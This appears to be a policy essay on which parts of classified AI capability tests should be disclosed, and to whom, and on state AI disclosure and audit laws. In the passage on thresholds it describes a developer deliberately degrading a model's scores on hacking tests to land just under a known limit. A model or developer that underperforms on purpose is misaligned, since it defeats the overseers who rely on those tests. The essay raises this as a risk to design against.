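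A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is unchanged. The tasks may still be impossible to solve, the testers may have run a different version, or somebody may have copied the scores incorrectly. An agency could also cheat by publishing one fingerprint for a threshold of 50 and another for 55, then showing the auditor whichever suited it. To prevent this, the rules would have to allow only one published fingerprint at a time for each test. Until someone trustworthy can open the file, the public has only the fingerprint.

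### Sorting the parts of a classified AI test

When officials classify a whole testing programme, they keep the name of the office in charge as secret as the instructions for breaking into a pump. They could instead decide who needs to see each part of the programme.

| Part of the test | Who could see it | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Everyone | People need to know whom to hold responsible | Lobbyists and foreign spies will know whom to approach |
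| Domains tested | Everyone | Specialists can point out a missing danger | Attackers learn what nobody tests |
| Number of models reviewed | Everyone | Shows whether companies use the process | With few models, readers can guess which they were |
| Appeal route | Everyone | Companies can't use a route they don't know about | Companies may appeal just to gain time |
| Error rates | Everyone | Show how far to trust the results | A rate from a few cases can mislead |
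| Results | Cleared overseers | They may show criminals which model to use | The developer needs them to fix its model |
| Threshold | Cleared overseers | A developer could aim just below it | Companies have to obey a limit they can't see |
| Tasks | Testers and a few inspectors | Developers could train on them | Fewer people will notice faulty tasks |
| Exploitable flaws | Testers, a few inspectors and whoever can fix them | Attackers could use them at once | People at risk can't protect themselves |

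The objections to the first four parts are fairly weak. The agency can name an office without naming its staff. Executive Order 14409 already revealed that the NSA's benchmark covers hacking, and an attacker can read the order to learn whether it covers toxins. If only two models went through review in a quarter, the agency could publish a yearly total instead. A company that appealed to gain time would gain little if the restrictions stayed in force until the ruling.

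Error rates are harder to publish well because they may be based on few cases. An agency could report how many tasks turned out to be broken, how often a second team got a different score, and how many decisions it later reversed. But suppose it cleared five models and none proved dangerous. Even if 45% of such clearances were mistakes, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in five. The agency should therefore publish the counts and explain how it looked for mistakes. Attackers can't learn from an error rate alone which model to use or how to use it, though the agency may fear that a high rate will encourage them.

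Disclosing a model's result and the threshold together is more dangerous than disclosing either alone. A developer who learns that its model scored 52 and that the threshold is 50 knows that the model needs to fail only three more tasks. The developer could make the model slightly worse at tests of hacking in general without seeing the tasks. If it learns only that its model was too good at breaking into industrial systems, it can work on the problem but can't aim for a score just below the threshold. The agency could give each developer this limited finding in confidence, and publish general results for all models together once newer models had replaced them.

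Keeping the threshold from the companies it applies to is the hardest of these choices to defend, since people normally have a right to know the rules they must follow. Describing the threshold in words would help. If officials announced that special rules apply to any model that can take over a well-defended network without human help, a company could plan for them, although it would still be unsure about borderline cases. The case for publishing the threshold itself would be much stronger if the government made the rules compulsory.

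Inspectors who choose their own sample of tasks can catch some of the faults that outsiders would have noticed. The worst mistake with exploitable flaws would be to keep them from the people who could fix them. At the 2004 hearing, the chairman, Christopher Shays, recalled a classified inspector general's study that found 40% of the army's chemical masks leaked. The army disputed the finding, and during the six-year argument soldiers kept wearing masks they didn't know were suspect. An agency that finds a flaw in a water pump should tell the manufacturer immediately. If the manufacturer hasn't fixed it after, say, 90 days, the agency should at least warn utilities to disconnect the pump from the internet.

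### What language models change

Publishing the harmless parts of a document is less safe if a rival can combine them. Klein, a former chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, fears that China and Russia will use language models to guess the text behind the black boxes in American documents. A model learns to predict missing words from the words around them. The size of a black box also shows roughly how long the missing text is, and leaked documents provide training examples. Even if most guesses are wrong, an analyst can follow up the promising ones.

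Klein described a plausible danger without testing it, but the same reasoning applies to the parts of an AI test. Suppose the NSA published only whether each model had crossed the agency's threshold. Outsiders could run the same models on a public hacking test. If models that scored 40, 48 and 55 had not crossed the threshold and models that scored 61 and 70 had, it would probably correspond to a public score between 55 and 61. A person could work this out by hand, and language models make it easy to try thousands of such combinations.

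Agencies can check for this by giving their own models everything already public, adding the proposed release, and asking them to guess the secret. The test won't show what a better model could infer next year, and nobody can take a published document back. Officials could also cite the risk of such inferences to withhold almost anything, since any fact might help reveal a secret when combined with others. A fair rule would require them to show a cleared reviewer the particular inference they fear. Klein himself opposed a drastic cut in what agencies publish because he thought it would damage public trust.

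Language models may also help agencies publish more. The State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and, by August 2024, had used them on more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes trials at a university laboratory and demonstrations of similar tools at the CIA, but gives no accuracy figures.

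A model that learns from past decisions will also learn the reviewers' excessive caution. In the 2006 audit, trained staff were clearly right in only 64% of the cases sampled. Wrongful releases could be serious too. A tool that wrongly released one page in 1,000 from a backlog of 600 million would expose 600,000 pages. Fitzpatrick thought that software should find the pages that deserve attention and people should make the final decisions. Experienced reviewers could check a random sample of the software's recommendations, and agencies could publish how often the reviewers disagree with them.

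### Evidence from state disclosure and audit laws

Legislators can also get evidence that was never classified, because several states require AI companies to produce it. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish how they handle severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois also requires independent audits. California's disclosure law has been in force since January 2026.

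A senator can quote a company's published safety plan in debate, show it to any specialist, and compare it with what the company told her in a closed briefing. An audit is even more useful because she doesn't have to take the company's word. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped two of the six models it had promised to test for hacking ability, the senator could cite that finding to a doubtful colleague and ask the NSA whether it had tested those two.

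These laws also have gaps. A company that promises little can easily pass an audit of whether it kept its promises. In California, companies may redact trade secrets or national security information from what they publish, though they must give a reason where they can and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports go to California officials and are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will get only a yearly summary without names.

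States also have no power over the federal side of the process. They can't make the NSA reveal its benchmark, and a developer that knows its classified score can't lawfully publish it. If the White House privately asks a company to delay a model, as it did with OpenAI, a state auditor may see the delay without learning what officials knew. The federal government may also weaken or replace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a national law that requires less, or with one that requires fuller reports to its own committees.
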